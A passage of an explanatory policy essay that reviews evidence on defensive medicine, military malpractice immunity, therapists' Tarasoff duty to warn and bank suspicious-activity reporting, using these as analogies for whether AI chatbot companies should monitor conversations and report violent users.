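Avraham and Schanzenbach's *The impact of tort reform on intensity of treatment* (2014) also found that fewer heart attack patients had a major procedure after states capped damages. Among those who did, more had bypass surgery and fewer had angioplasty, which is less invasive. They suggested that doctors were choosing the riskier but better-paid operation. Moghtaderi and colleagues dispute this because the cardiologists who advise patients don't perform bypass surgery and so don't earn the fee.

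The evidence of defensive practice is clearer for other services. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a 2022 study in which doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics after states capped damages, with no detectable rise in hospital admissions that antibiotics could have prevented. In a 2016 study, doctors ordered fewer X-rays at office visits.

### Caesarean deliveries

For Caesareans, researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod (2008) found that Caesareans became more common after caps but less common after states reformed joint and several liability. Joint and several liability lets a plaintiff collect the whole award from any one defendant, often the one with the most money, such as a hospital. The reform makes each defendant pay only its own share, which can leave the doctor paying more. It therefore probably increased doctors' exposure to lawsuits,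 while caps reduced it.

These results make sense if obstetricians perform some Caesareans for money or convenience and fear of lawsuits discourages this. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Currie and MacLeod found complications changed in the same directions, rising after caps and falling after the joint-and-several reform.

In 2009, CBO drew the opposite prediction from the same research, suggesting that doctors might provide fewer services after caps and more after joint-and-several reform. That would hold for services that doctors provide as protection against lawsuits, but the prediction reverses for services that expose them to lawsuits. A Caesarean can be either kind, depending on the patient.

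Differences between patients may explain why five later studies found no effect of caps on Caesareans in their main sample or an important part of it. Cano-Urbina and Montanera (2018) argued that lower malpractice pressure reduces treatment for patients with good access to care and increases it for those with poor access. In their data, Caesareans fell by 3 per cent after caps among mothers with good access, but rose among women who had late prenatal care or none. An average across all mothers would hide both changes. Across obstetric procedures, Courtemanche and Garuccio counted ten findings of a decrease after tort reforms, ten of an increase and 30 of no detectable effect.

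### Changing the standard of care

Some states have changed the standard that doctors must meet, rather than the damages they owe for failing to meet it. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made it much harder to sue over emergency care by requiring patients to prove gross negligence, which is far worse than an ordinary lapse. Daniel Waxman and colleagues (2014) studied how emergency doctors responded. If the doctors had been ordering scans mainly because they feared suits over ordinary mistakes, they should have ordered far fewer after the change.

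According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, researchers found no evidence that emergency doctors ordered fewer scans after three states sharply limited their malpractice liability to cases of gross negligence. Charges per visit fell in Georgia but not detectably in the other two states. Doctors may not have trusted the new protection, since a patient's lawyer could still sue and argue that a mistake was grossly negligent. They may also have been scanning out of habit or because patients expected it.

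Michael Frakes (2013) found much larger effects from a different legal change, in which courts in some states stopped judging doctors by local customs and began judging them by national practice. Treatment rates in those states then moved towards the national norm. Stockley cites the study as evidence that large changes in the standard of care lead to large changes in treatment, and says that CBO's estimates of small effects from caps may not apply to reforms of this kind. Frakes (2015) distinguished changes in how the law sets standards from changes in remedies, such as caps, which make up most of the reforms legislatures have passed.

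The contrast with the emergency rooms suggests that doctors respond more when the law specifies which conduct is safe than when it only excuses more mistakes. If a court will compare a doctor with other doctors, the obvious protection is to do what they do. Neither a cap nor a gross-negligence rule changes what other doctors do. A national standard changes whom doctors are compared with, and it can lead them to do less as well as more, depending on how doctors in their area practised before.

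### Does liability protect patients?

Malpractice law is supposed to prevent injuries as well as pay for them, so a reform that saves money could also make care more dangerous. The Harvard Medical Practice Study of hospital care in New York State in 1984 suggests that doctors and hospitals escape most of the cost of their negligence. According to *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (Kessler, 1999), the study found that medical care injured nearly 4 per cent of hospital patients, about a quarter of them through negligence, and that only one in 15 negligently injured patients received compensation. At those rates, 10,000 admissions would lead to about 100 negligent injuries and seven payments for them.

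Five-sixths of the cases that received compensation showed no evidence of negligence. The severity of the injury predicted payment better than fault did. Doctors therefore have too little reason to prevent negligent injuries, since most cost them nothing, but a strong reason to prepare a defence in case any patient does badly. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts this mixture of too little and too much care when legal standards are uncertain.

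Some studies have found more harm to patients when liability fell. Zabinski and Black (2022) found more non-fatal safety incidents after damage caps, though no detectable change in deaths after hospitalisation. Cotet (2012) found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. Lakdawalla and Seabury (2009) estimated that a 10 per cent cut in malpractice costs would raise the overall US death rate by 0.2 per cent. The Congressional Budget Office relied mainly on the same paper for its 2009 estimate of the savings from malpractice reform, so anyone who cites those savings should also take the estimated increase in deaths seriously.

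Frakes and Anupam Jena (2016) found no relationship between caps and the quality of care. But they found that stricter legal standards reduced preventable complications in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable effect where it was already good. So liability may protect patients best when it requires weak hospitals to meet a standard that others already meet.

Several other studies, including Kessler and McClellan's, found no rise in mortality after reforms, and Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps do not generally harm patients. But mortality is a crude measure of negligence, because most errors don't kill anyone and a few additional deaths would be hard to detect among elderly people with heart disease. Zabinski and Black measured something closer to the injuries that malpractice law is meant to prevent, so their result deserves more weight than another finding of no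 change in deaths.

Caps may also help some patients by keeping doctors in practice. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite one study that found more doctors in rural areas after caps, though not overall, and another that found more in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but not in low-risk ones. Residents of a town that would otherwise have no obstetrician could gain from a cap even if it made the average obstetrician slightly less careful.

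### Why the studies disagree

The studies of the 2000s cover millions of patients but only nine to 11 states that adopted caps. If something else changed in a few of those states at the same time, such as how insurers paid hospitals, it could bias the results, and adding more patients would not correct that. One of the larger estimates also comes from a weaker method. AHRQ's *Medical malpractice laws capping damage payments appear to lower State health care* reports a study by two of the federal agency's researchers, who estimated that caps saved 3 to 4 per cent of state health spending. Courtemanche and Garuccio classify the study as showing only an association.

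Medicine also changed between the two waves of caps. Kessler and McClellan later found that, for patients with less severe heart disease, reforms saved less money where many people belonged to managed care plans, which limit treatments of little benefit. Those plans had presumably already cut some of the defensive care that a cap would have removed.

Most of the data come from Medicare, whose patients rarely sue. Stockley cites an estimate that elderly people account for 35 per cent of medical spending but only 10 per cent of malpractice payouts. Doctors may be more defensive with younger patients, about whom researchers know less.

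The usual method can also give biased results when states adopt caps in different years, because it partly compares later adopters with earlier ones, whose spending may still be responding to their own caps. Few existing studies correct for this. New caps would let researchers use better methods, but states have passed few reforms since 2010. Malpractice premiums have begun to rise again, however, and the American Medical Association was pressing for more reforms in late 2025.

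Reviewers can also reach different conclusions from the same studies. Courtemanche and Garuccio, whose work the Kentucky Hospital Association funded, conclude that caps reduce overall use of care and spending. Yet they describe the causal evidence on broad spending as mixed, and the two main Medicare studies of the 2000s suggest that caps raise spending on doctors' services. Stockley's more cautious conclusion, that caps have no clear effect on Medicare spending and produce a small saving for younger patients, fits the evidence better.

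If caps cut payouts by a third but change total spending by only a per cent or two in either direction, modest limits on liability will not eliminate much defensive medicine. Fear of lawsuits could still have a substantial effect, because a doctor in a state with a cap can still spend years fighting a claim. Kessler and McClellan projected that cutting the burden of legal defence by a quarter would reduce the intensity of treatment for elderly heart patients by about 6 per cent. A stronger test would remove the possibility of a lawsuit altogether, as the law does for some patients in military hospitals.

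## Military hospitals where some patients cannot sue

Active-duty American service members cannot sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their spouses and children can sue over their own treatment in the same hospital. Researchers can therefore see what doctors do when a lawsuit is impossible, whereas a damage cap only makes a lawsuit less costly to lose.

The rule comes from *Feres v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision that stops service members from suing the government over injuries connected with their service. The Congressional Research Service (2021) says the rule is meant to keep judges out of sensitive military affairs, and that many lower courts have applied it to medical malpractice. Because the rule wasn't designed to change how doctors practise, its effects are easier to study than those of a damages cap, which a state may pass because premiums or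 medical costs are already rising.

### Four groups of patients

The Military Health System covers 9.4 million service members, family members and military retirees, according to the *National Security Snapshot* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office. It runs its own hospitals and pays civilian ones to treat its patients. Whether a patient can sue depends on who the patient is and where the treatment takes place.

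| Patient | Treated in a military hospital | Treated in a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Service member on active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Dependent or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

Michael Frakes, a law professor at Duke University, and Jonathan Gruber, an economist at MIT, compared these groups in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019). They used records from 2003 to 2013 and focused on hospital stays, where lawsuits are more likely than in outpatient care.

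Service members differ from dependents in age and health, and military hospitals differ from civilian ones, so comparing any two of the four groups would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber used all four in a difference-in-differences comparison, the method behind most studies of caps. Leaving out the adjustments for age, diagnosis and so on, the calculation is

ln(y) = a + bM + cA + d(M × A)

where y measures how intensively the hospital treated the patient, M is 1 for a military hospital and 0 for a civilian one, and A is 1 for a service member and 0 for anyone else. The coefficient b captures what is different about military hospitals in general, and c what is different about service members in general. Only service members in military hospitals have both M and A equal to 1, so d captures whatever is special about that group, which should be mainly that its members can't sue.

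One check in the study's appendix covers conditions for which at least 20 per cent of admissions fall on a weekend, a sign that patients cannot easily put off treatment. In civilian hospitals, where everybody can sue, service members received about 3.5 per cent more intensive treatment than similar dependents. In military hospitals the gap was 0.1 per cent. The difference between the two gaps, 3.4 per cent, is the estimated effect of immunity.

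### What base closures add

Patients have some choice of hospital, which could bias the comparison. If service members with complicated illnesses tended to choose civilian hospitals while dependents with the same illnesses stayed on the base, immunity would appear to reduce treatment even if it had no effect on doctors' decisions.

To deal with this, Frakes and Gruber used the closure of 15 military hospitals, most of them under a national programme of base closures, which nearby patients had not chosen. After a closure, people who had lived within 40 miles of a military hospital became 23 per cent less likely to receive hospital care in any military facility. Moving to a civilian hospital gave service members the right to sue but did not change dependents' legal position, so the dependents' results show the effect of changing hospitals by itself.

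In the year after the closure, treatment of service members in the affected areas became 3 to 4 per cent more intensive relative to that of dependents. This supports the main finding, but the increase looks too large, because the closures moved only about 13 in every 100 service members who needed a hospital. If each of those 13 had received 5 per cent more treatment, the average would have risen by less than 1 per cent. Something else may have changed for service members when their hospital closed, or the estimate may be imprecise.

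The study's fuller calculation uses each patient's distance from the nearest military hospital. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from NBER, the research bureau that first circulated the paper, reports that both approaches gave estimates of about 5 per cent.

### Fewer tests, and no measurable harm

Most of the effect came from diagnostic testing. Patients who could not sue received 22 per cent less of it than those who could, according to NBER. The tests included X-rays, CT and MRI scans, heart monitoring and endoscopies, in which a doctor passes a camera into the body. Most of these tests carry little risk for the patient, and a doctor who skipped one may have trouble explaining why to a jury.

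LaPointe's *Medical Liability Immunity Reduces Defensive Medicine, Costs by 5%* reports that the effect was also stronger in states without caps on noneconomic damages. That makes sense, since caps already remove some of the pressure that immunity would remove. The result is harder to reconcile with the Medicare studies in which scans became more common after caps, though those studies cover elderly patients, who rarely sue.

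Five per cent is modest compared with the figure from Tom Price, a former US health secretary, who LaPointe notes had attributed as much as 26 per cent of health spending to defensive medicine. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs* (2018), Gruber said that defensive medicine is real but has a limited effect on American health spending. The result also casts some doubt on the savings of 5 to 9 per cent that Kessler and McClellan credited to the reforms of the 1980s, because limiting awards should not save more than abolishing lawsuits. However, the patients they studied were much older and sicker.

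When dependents sue over care in a military hospital, the defendant is the US government, so the doctor does not pay the damages. Doctors still treated dependents more intensively than patients who couldn't sue. This suggests that doctors fear being sued as well as having to pay, and a cap on damages limits only the payment.

Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to the patients who could not sue. They looked at deaths, unplanned readmissions and safety incidents, all of them rare. Across the whole sample, 0.47 per cent of patients died within 90 days and 4 per cent had an unplanned readmission within 30. If the 90-day death rate rose by a tenth, there would be roughly one extra death in every 2,100 stays, which a comparison of four different groups could miss. A skipped scan might also delay a cancer diagnosis and cause a death only years later.

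The published abstract calls the evidence "suggestive", which seems right to me. Service members in military hospitals differ from the other three groups in more than their right to sue. For example, doctors might shorten their treatment because their commanders want them back on duty. The four-way comparison would count the shorter treatment as an effect of immunity.

### More Caesareans under immunity

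Frakes and Gruber left childbirth out of their count of diagnostic tests because the records did not show fetal monitoring separately. They then studied childbirth on its own in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (2020) and found the opposite effect. Immunity increased both Caesareans and the overall intensity of treatment, again with no measurable harm. MIT News puts the increase in Caesareans at about 4 per cent, which would take a hospital from 25 Caesareans per 100 babies to 26.

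This study also used the base closures, and it compared births to the same mother. A woman might have one child while serving and another after leaving the forces, while still covered as a dependent. Comparing her two deliveries controls for anything about her health that stayed the same between them, which comparing soldiers with other people's wives cannot do. Her age and delivery history still differ between the two births, and a first Caesarean makes a second more likely.

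A doctor can lose a lawsuit for failing to act or for acting. Doctors can guard against a missed diagnosis, which is an error of omission, by ordering another test. A Caesarean can also protect them, because parents may sue if a baby is injured during a vaginal delivery that went on too long. But a Caesarean is major surgery, and the mother can sue if the surgeon injures her. In the military data, doctors operated more when patients could not sue, which suggests that the fear of being sued over the surgery was slightly stronger.

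In 2019 a trainee doctor at an Army hospital cut an artery during Lauren Palladini's Caesarean, and after several haemorrhages Palladini had to have a hysterectomy at the age of 22. Nieberg (2026) reports in *The military has approved less than 10% of medical malpractice claims* that she could not sue because she was a serving soldier, though a civilian with the same injury could have.

The result fits Currie and MacLeod's finding that Caesareans became more common after damage caps. Surgeons in other fields may respond similarly. *State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment* examined torn shoulder tendons and fractures of the upper arm, and found that surgery rates were 1 to 9 percentage points lower in states where the law put more pressure on doctors. This is only an association between state laws and surgery rates.

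### How far the results apply

Military doctors are more likely than other American doctors to earn a salary, so an extra test usually brings them no money. Without the threat of a lawsuit, they have little reason to keep ordering it. A doctor who earns a fee for each test might keep ordering extra tests anyway, and immunity would then save less.

Service members are also younger and healthier than most patients. Doctors might be less defensive with them because they seldom have a serious hidden illness, or more defensive because a young person's death or disability would lead to a larger award. When Frakes and Gruber added children and people over 60 to the comparison group, some of their estimates rose to between 10 and 13 per cent. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but its size evidently depends on which patients are compared with service members.

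The immunity has changed slightly since the study. The Congressional Research Service explains that in 2019 the House of Representatives voted to let service members sue for malpractice, but the final law only created an administrative procedure for requesting compensation. The military decides these claims itself, and no court can review its final decision. The regulations, eCFR's *Medical Malpractice Claims by Members of the Uniformed Services* (2021), don't allow discovery, and they let the military rely on confidential reviews of the patient's care without showing them to the patient.

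Few claims succeed. By May 2026, service members and their families had filed 764 claims, and the military had approved 73 and paid about $15 million, according to Nieberg. The Department of War's *Medical Malpractice Claims* (2026) reports that the department completed 80 claims in the year to September 2024 and offered a settlement in 12. The department rejected 25 because the care was adequate or had not caused the injury, and 27 because the patient had not fixed a faulty application, for example by supplying an expert's report.

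Frakes and Gruber's records end in 2013, so the new procedure can't have affected their results. A repeat of the study with recent records would compare patients who can sue with patients who can make a claim that usually fails. If doctors began ordering more tests for service members after 2020, that would suggest that even a weak complaints procedure can lead them to practice defensively.

### Doctors and AI companies as defendants

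The 22 per cent fall in testing is the most relevant result for AI companies. Scanning conversations, keeping logs and having staff review flags all gather information, as diagnostic tests do. They carry little legal risk for the company that adds them, and their absence looks bad after a disaster. If liability is increasing safety monitoring, the increase should be clearest in these steps.

A referral to the police is more like a Caesarean, because it is a drastic act that can injure an identifiable person. Liability could therefore restrain referrals as well as encourage them. But a user who gets a needless police visit may have no claim, given how narrow Volokh found the privacy torts to be, whereas a mother injured by her surgeon has a strong one. Until such users can win in court, companies face a much lower risk of liability for reporting than surgeons do for operating.

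The 5 per cent figure doesn't apply directly to chatbot monitoring. When a doctor orders an unnecessary scan, the hospital bills an insurer, and the patient who undergoes the scan is also the person it might help. Extra monitoring by a chatbot company affects everyone who uses the service, including the vast majority who threaten nobody. If the danger is violence, the person protected by the monitoring is often a stranger to the user. Monitoring for signs of suicide is closer to medicine, since the user who loses some privacy may be the person whose life is saved.

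Hospitals also have practical limits on testing, since a scanner can take only so many patients a day and an insurer can refuse to pay. Monitoring software can scan another million conversations at little cost. Human review is more expensive, so fear of lawsuits may increase automated scanning and storage much more than it increases careful reading by staff.

Doctors decide about one patient at a time, and they can treat a soldier differently from the soldier's wife. A company that adjusts its classifier may change the monitoring of millions of people at once. A large verdict could therefore have a faster and wider effect than it would in medicine. That effect would also be harder to measure, because the company would not have kept monitoring a similar group of users in the old way.

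Researchers would also struggle to judge the results. Hospitals record deaths and readmissions, so Frakes and Gruber could look for harm. Attacks by chatbot users are far rarer than deaths in hospital, and nobody routinely counts the people who stop confiding in a chatbot or whom police visit because of a false alarm. Therapists are a closer comparison here because their duty to warn protects someone other than the patient, and researchers have compared homicide rates in states with and without that duty.

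## Therapists and the duty to warn

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff, a student who had rejected him. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, with the agreement of two psychiatrists, asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then told the staff to take no further action and destroy the therapy notes. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

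This is her parents' account, which the California Supreme Court summarised in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The therapists reported the threat to the police, but this did not protect her. The parents sued the therapists, the police and the university, mainly because nobody had told the family.

### The two rulings

The court decided the case twice. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1974), it held that the therapists had a duty to warn Tarasoff. *Warning Third Parties* (Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that the court also held that the police could be liable, on the theory that their bungled detention of Poddar had discouraged him from therapy and so increased the danger. After psychiatric and psychological associations objected, the court took the unusual step of rehearing the case.

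In 1976 the court rejected the claim against the police and gave therapists a broader duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, a therapist might need to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps. The parents could sue over the failure to warn, but a state law protected the therapists from liability for failing to confine Poddar.

People generally have no legal duty to prevent someone else's crime, but courts make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. The California Supreme Court held that treating a patient creates such a relationship, and cited earlier cases in which doctors were liable for not warning a patient's family about a contagious disease. A therapist's duty begins when the therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient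 poses a serious threat to someone.

Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had actually predicted violence. He thought that holding therapists liable for what they should have predicted would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

The majority accepted that therapists often predict violence wrongly, but called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. It also said that therapists should not routinely reveal threats, since patients carry out few of them.

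Justice William Clark predicted in dissent that the duty would cause "a net increase in violence". He argued that some dangerous people would avoid treatment, others would hide their violent thoughts, and a warning would destroy the trust that treatment depends on. Therapists who could be sued for staying silent would, when in doubt, protect themselves by warning someone or committing the patient to hospital. Clark cited a group of 989 patients whom psychiatrists had considered too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. A court decision forced their transfer to ordinary hospitals, and within a year only seven had behaved dangerously enough to be sent back.

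The majority dismissed such predictions of harm to therapy as speculative. An earlier ruling that allowed courts to compel some disclosures by therapists had not visibly damaged psychotherapy in California.

### How therapists responded

In 1984, Daniel Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch published a survey of psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers in eight metropolitan areas. It found that between 1975 and 1980, therapists across the country became more willing to protect potential victims, but willingness to warn rose more in California than elsewhere. That difference suggests that the Tarasoff ruling changed what therapists did, although its influence had clearly spread to states where it did not apply.

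Rosenhan and colleagues report that the simpler duty to warn from the 1974 ruling had affected the surveyed therapists' knowledge and behaviour far more than the broader duty that replaced it. A warning is a definite act that a therapist can prove, whereas reasonable care could mean almost anything. Three-quarters of the respondents also believed they could make at least probable predictions of violence, which is hard to reconcile with the record that Clark cited.

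Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, also reports from the same survey that 86 per cent of the psychologists knew about the duty and that psychologists were 30 per cent more likely than before to commit patients against their will. Clark had predicted the increase in commitments. The 30 per cent figure doesn't show how many of the committed patients were dangerous, so some of the additional commitments may have prevented violence.

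Other surveys asked therapists how patients had reacted. In a 1978 study, a quarter of therapists saw patients become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. Rosenhan and colleagues surveyed 872 therapists in 1987, and 60 per cent thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards points out that therapists who wanted to be rid of the duty had a reason to exaggerate its harm, as doctors have when they answer surveys about malpractice.

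In *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim*, clinicians who had given warnings reported that a warning had little effect on the therapeutic relationship in most cases, or even improved it. Their reports are good evidence against Clark's claim that a warning destroys trust, but they don't cover people who never entered therapy because they feared exposure, or patients who kept quiet.

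### Narrower duties

Courts at first extended the duty, and in 1983 a federal appeals court found that a therapist could owe it even when the patient had made no specific threat. Therapists asked for clearer limits, and the California legislature responded with a statute that took effect in 1986. Under it, a therapist can be liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against an identifiable victim. The statute also provides a safe harbour: a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police is protected even if the attack still happens. A 2004 appeal ruling broadened the duty again, according to the Daily Journal.

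Other states wrote similar limits into their laws. Arizona's duty applies only when a patient explicitly threatens imminent serious harm to an identifiable victim and apparently has the intent and ability to carry it out. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states with a mandatory duty and 17 with a permissive one. The other four recognise neither. A permissive law protects therapists from liability for breaching confidentiality if they disclose a threat, but doesn't penalise them for staying silent.

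In Calfee and Craswell's model, vague standards can make defendants too careful, and these statutes remove much of the vagueness. A therapist who has heard no threat has little legal reason to warn anyone. But the statutes also give a nervous therapist a reason not to ask about violence, because a threat the patient never voices creates no duty.

The California statute led to few reports in San Francisco. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* examined police and court records there and found only 337 notifications in five years, about 67 a year. Most came from staff without doctorates at public hospitals and crisis clinics. The study concluded that clinicians rarely met the duty as the law specified. Of the patients whose threats led to a notification, 14 per cent were later arrested, but this figure does not measure how many attacks the notifications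 prevented.

Therapists may report so little because a mistaken report can hurt them. They can lose the patient, and the patient can sue. California law allows triple damages for some wilful breaches of confidentiality. In the earlier calculation of when a report is worth making, a therapist therefore bears a fair part of the harm from a false report, while an AI company bears almost none. So the small number of notifications in San Francisco is only weak evidence that AI companies under the same duty would report as rarely.

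### Did the duty increase homicides?

In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction about violence by comparing states. Edwards estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised a state's homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5 per cent. In a state of five million, that would be 20 more killings a year.

The 2011 version, part of a doctoral dissertation, sets out the method. It covers the years 1981 to 2003, during which about 80 per cent of states changed their law in some way. In simplified form, the model is

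ln(h) = aM + bD + state effect + year effect + controls

where h is the homicide rate, M is 1 if the state has a mandatory duty that year, and D is 1 if it has a permissive one. This is another difference-in-differences comparison, in which a measures the change in a state's homicides after it adopts a mandatory duty, compared with states that did not change their law at that time. The controls include unemployment, police spending, other crimes and the number of psychiatrists.

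Mandatory duties to warn were associated with about 5 per cent more homicides, and permissive duties with almost no change. When Edwards excluded killings by strangers, the estimate for mandatory duties rose to between 10 and 13 per cent. That pattern makes sense because a patient is more likely to name a relative or former partner as a target than a stranger.

Edwards suggests that patients conceal violent thoughts or avoid therapy altogether, and that therapists turn away patients who might expose them to a lawsuit. Turning patients away is avoidance behaviour, like an obstetrician refusing to take on a risky pregnancy. Edwards had no data on who received therapy or what patients said in it, so the study cannot show whether any of this happened.

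The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides. If American figures were similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5 per cent. The group could be larger if it includes people whom the duty kept out of treatment, but the effect would still be very large for a rule that San Francisco's clinicians seldom followed exactly.

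Evidence from four states points the other way. Courts in Alabama, Georgia, Hawaii and North Carolina had indicated that they would probably impose a duty in a suitable case. If fear of liability makes patients and therapists avoid each other, homicides should have risen in these states too, though perhaps by less. Instead, homicides by people other than strangers fell by about 17 per cent. With so few states, the fall may have had nothing to do with therapists, but the same is true of the rise elsewhere.

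About half of the laws date from 1985 to 1991, when crack cocaine was increasing killings much more in some cities than in others. A year effect removes only the changes that all states shared, and Edwards acknowledges that good state-level measures of crack use are scarce. The study also uses the method that can give misleading results when states change their laws at different times, as does much of the research on damage caps.

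Edwards tried to rule out other explanations. Laws made by courts and laws made by legislatures had similar estimated effects, which makes it less likely that politicians were reacting to rising crime. Homicides showed no sign of rising before the laws took effect. The duties also had no clear effect on car theft, robbery or manslaughter, which therapists would rarely hear about in advance. But the manslaughter check is weaker than it looks, because one of the dissertation's two manslaughter tables repeats the homicide results almost digit for digit, evidently by mistake, and the estimates in the other are too imprecise to exclude a 5 per cent rise.

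The estimate for permissive duties is also imprecise. It is close to zero, but the data are compatible with a change of 10 per cent either way, so they don't support Edwards's advice that states could reduce homicides by making the duty permissive. Clark's prediction remains plausible, and nobody has shown that the duty saves lives on balance, but the 5 per cent figure is too fragile to settle the question.

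### The case for a chatbot duty

Anat Lior argues that AI companies should have a similar duty, partly in response to a mass shooting in British Columbia by a user whom OpenAI had suspended but not reported. Lior thinks this duty is easier to justify than the therapists' duty because AI companies owe their users less confidentiality.

A duty to warn would also let courts ask the familiar question of what a company knew and whether it responded reasonably. They would not first have to decide whether a chatbot is legally a product or find the defect in a model that nobody fully understands. In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, an article from The Conversation, Lior proposes a narrow duty that would apply only after software has flagged a user's behaviour and a person has reviewed it.

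Weak confidentiality rules make a report easier for the company to defend, but the report is no less harmful to the user. American law protects what patients tell therapists because people need to speak freely to get help. Someone who tells a chatbot about violent thoughts may need that freedom just as much, even if no statute recognises it. Clark's worry that people will stop talking therefore applies to chatbots too.

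Lior acknowledges several objections, starting with accuracy. The staff who review flagged conversations are not clinicians, and even clinicians predict violence badly. A chatbot company's task is also harder than a clinician's because a much smaller share of its users are dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a screening method catches 90 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones.

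| | Therapists' patients | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Dangerous people among them | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous people caught | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless people picked out | 99 | About 100,000 |
| False alarms per real threat caught | About 1 | About 1,100 |

The method is equally accurate in both columns. Human reviewers could dismiss many of the false alarms, but to reach the same balance they would have to be far better than a therapist at telling real threats from false ones.

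Surveillance is also a greater danger with AI companies than with therapists, because an AI company holds medical, legal and personal conversations from millions of people, while a therapist can reveal the secrets of only a few dozen patients. Lior warns that too broad a duty could encourage companies to watch their users and could allow governments to collect what the companies find. Volokh had made the same argument about landlords and employers.

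A duty that depends on knowledge could also lead companies to monitor less. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness, and they probably would if a company switched off its monitoring altogether. But a company could make its classifier a little less sensitive and say it wanted fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms would benefit users, so a court would struggle to tell whether the company was really trying to avoid knowledge that would trigger the duty.

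### Where the comparison breaks down

*Tarasoff* did not require therapists to go looking for danger. Moore, the therapist, learned of Poddar's plan during ordinary treatment, and the California Supreme Court said it would sometimes be unreasonable to make a therapist question a patient or investigate to identify a victim. An AI company learns of most threats only if it scans for them. A duty based on what it should have known would therefore be partly a duty to search everyone's conversations.

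The ruling also assumed a profession with standards that a court could judge the therapist by. Clark doubted that psychiatry had such standards for predicting violence, and the reviewers at AI companies have even less of a shared discipline. A court might instead compare each company with its competitors. Each company would then be safest doing what the others do, much as American doctors moved towards the national norm when courts began to judge them by it. If most companies reported users readily, the rest would have to follow.

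A therapist can often work out who is in danger, but many violent conversations with chatbots mention no particular target, so the company has nobody to warn except the police. Most state laws would impose no duty on a therapist in that position.

The special relationship is the weakest part of the comparison. A therapist agrees to treat a patient and gets to know that person over time, while the company behind a general-purpose chatbot may know little more than a user's email address, and a violent message may be part of a draft crime novel. In some ways the company resembles the campus police, who knew about Poddar's threat and had detained him, but owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. A company that sold its chatbot as a therapist would be closer to Moore's position.

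A company could still owe a duty without such a relationship if its own product had made the user more dangerous. The court noted in 1976 that people who create an unreasonable risk of physical harm, even if they realise it only later, must take reasonable care to prevent that harm. It found no facts to support such a claim against the police. If a chatbot had encouraged an attacker, the plaintiff might find supporting facts in the transcript.

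## Banks that report too many customers

Therapists have reasons to hesitate before reporting a patient, but a bank that reports a customer by mistake risks almost nothing. American banks and other financial firms send the government about 13,000 reports on customers a day.

Regulators' fines, not tort law, push banks to report customers. Banks are still the closest parallel that has been measured to an AI company deciding whether to refer a user to the police, because both pay for the cases they miss but not for the innocent people they report.

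### What banks must report

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report on a customer's transaction. Firms file it with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to file if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank must also report a transaction that is unusual for the customer if it can find no reasonable explanation. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect at first. Casinos, money transmitters, stockbrokers, insurers and several other kinds of firm have similar duties, according to FinCEN (2025).

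Because of the words "reason to suspect", a bank can break the rule without having noticed anything. The law provides for civil and criminal penalties. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the year to September 2025, against TD Bank, the cash carrier Brink's and a casino. These were for breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, which covers record-keeping and other duties as well as SARs.

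A customer cannot win damages from a bank because it filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). Congress created this protection in 1992, and a federal court in Texas upheld it in 2004, as FinCEN's *Federal Court Reaffirms Protections for Financial Institutions* explains. The protection also covers reports the bank had no duty to make.

The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and it must refuse to hand the report over even under subpoena. Customers therefore rarely get a chance to correct a mistake. Bank staff were unsure how much they could say, so regulators issued a clarification in September 2026. According to Banking Dive, staff may discuss suspicious transactions with a customer, and even the possible closure of the account, as long as they don't reveal that the bank has filed a SAR or plans to.

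### The crying-wolf model

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts argued that heavy fines for missed cases can make reports useless. If a bank reports every customer, the authorities learn no more about whom to investigate than if it had reported nobody.

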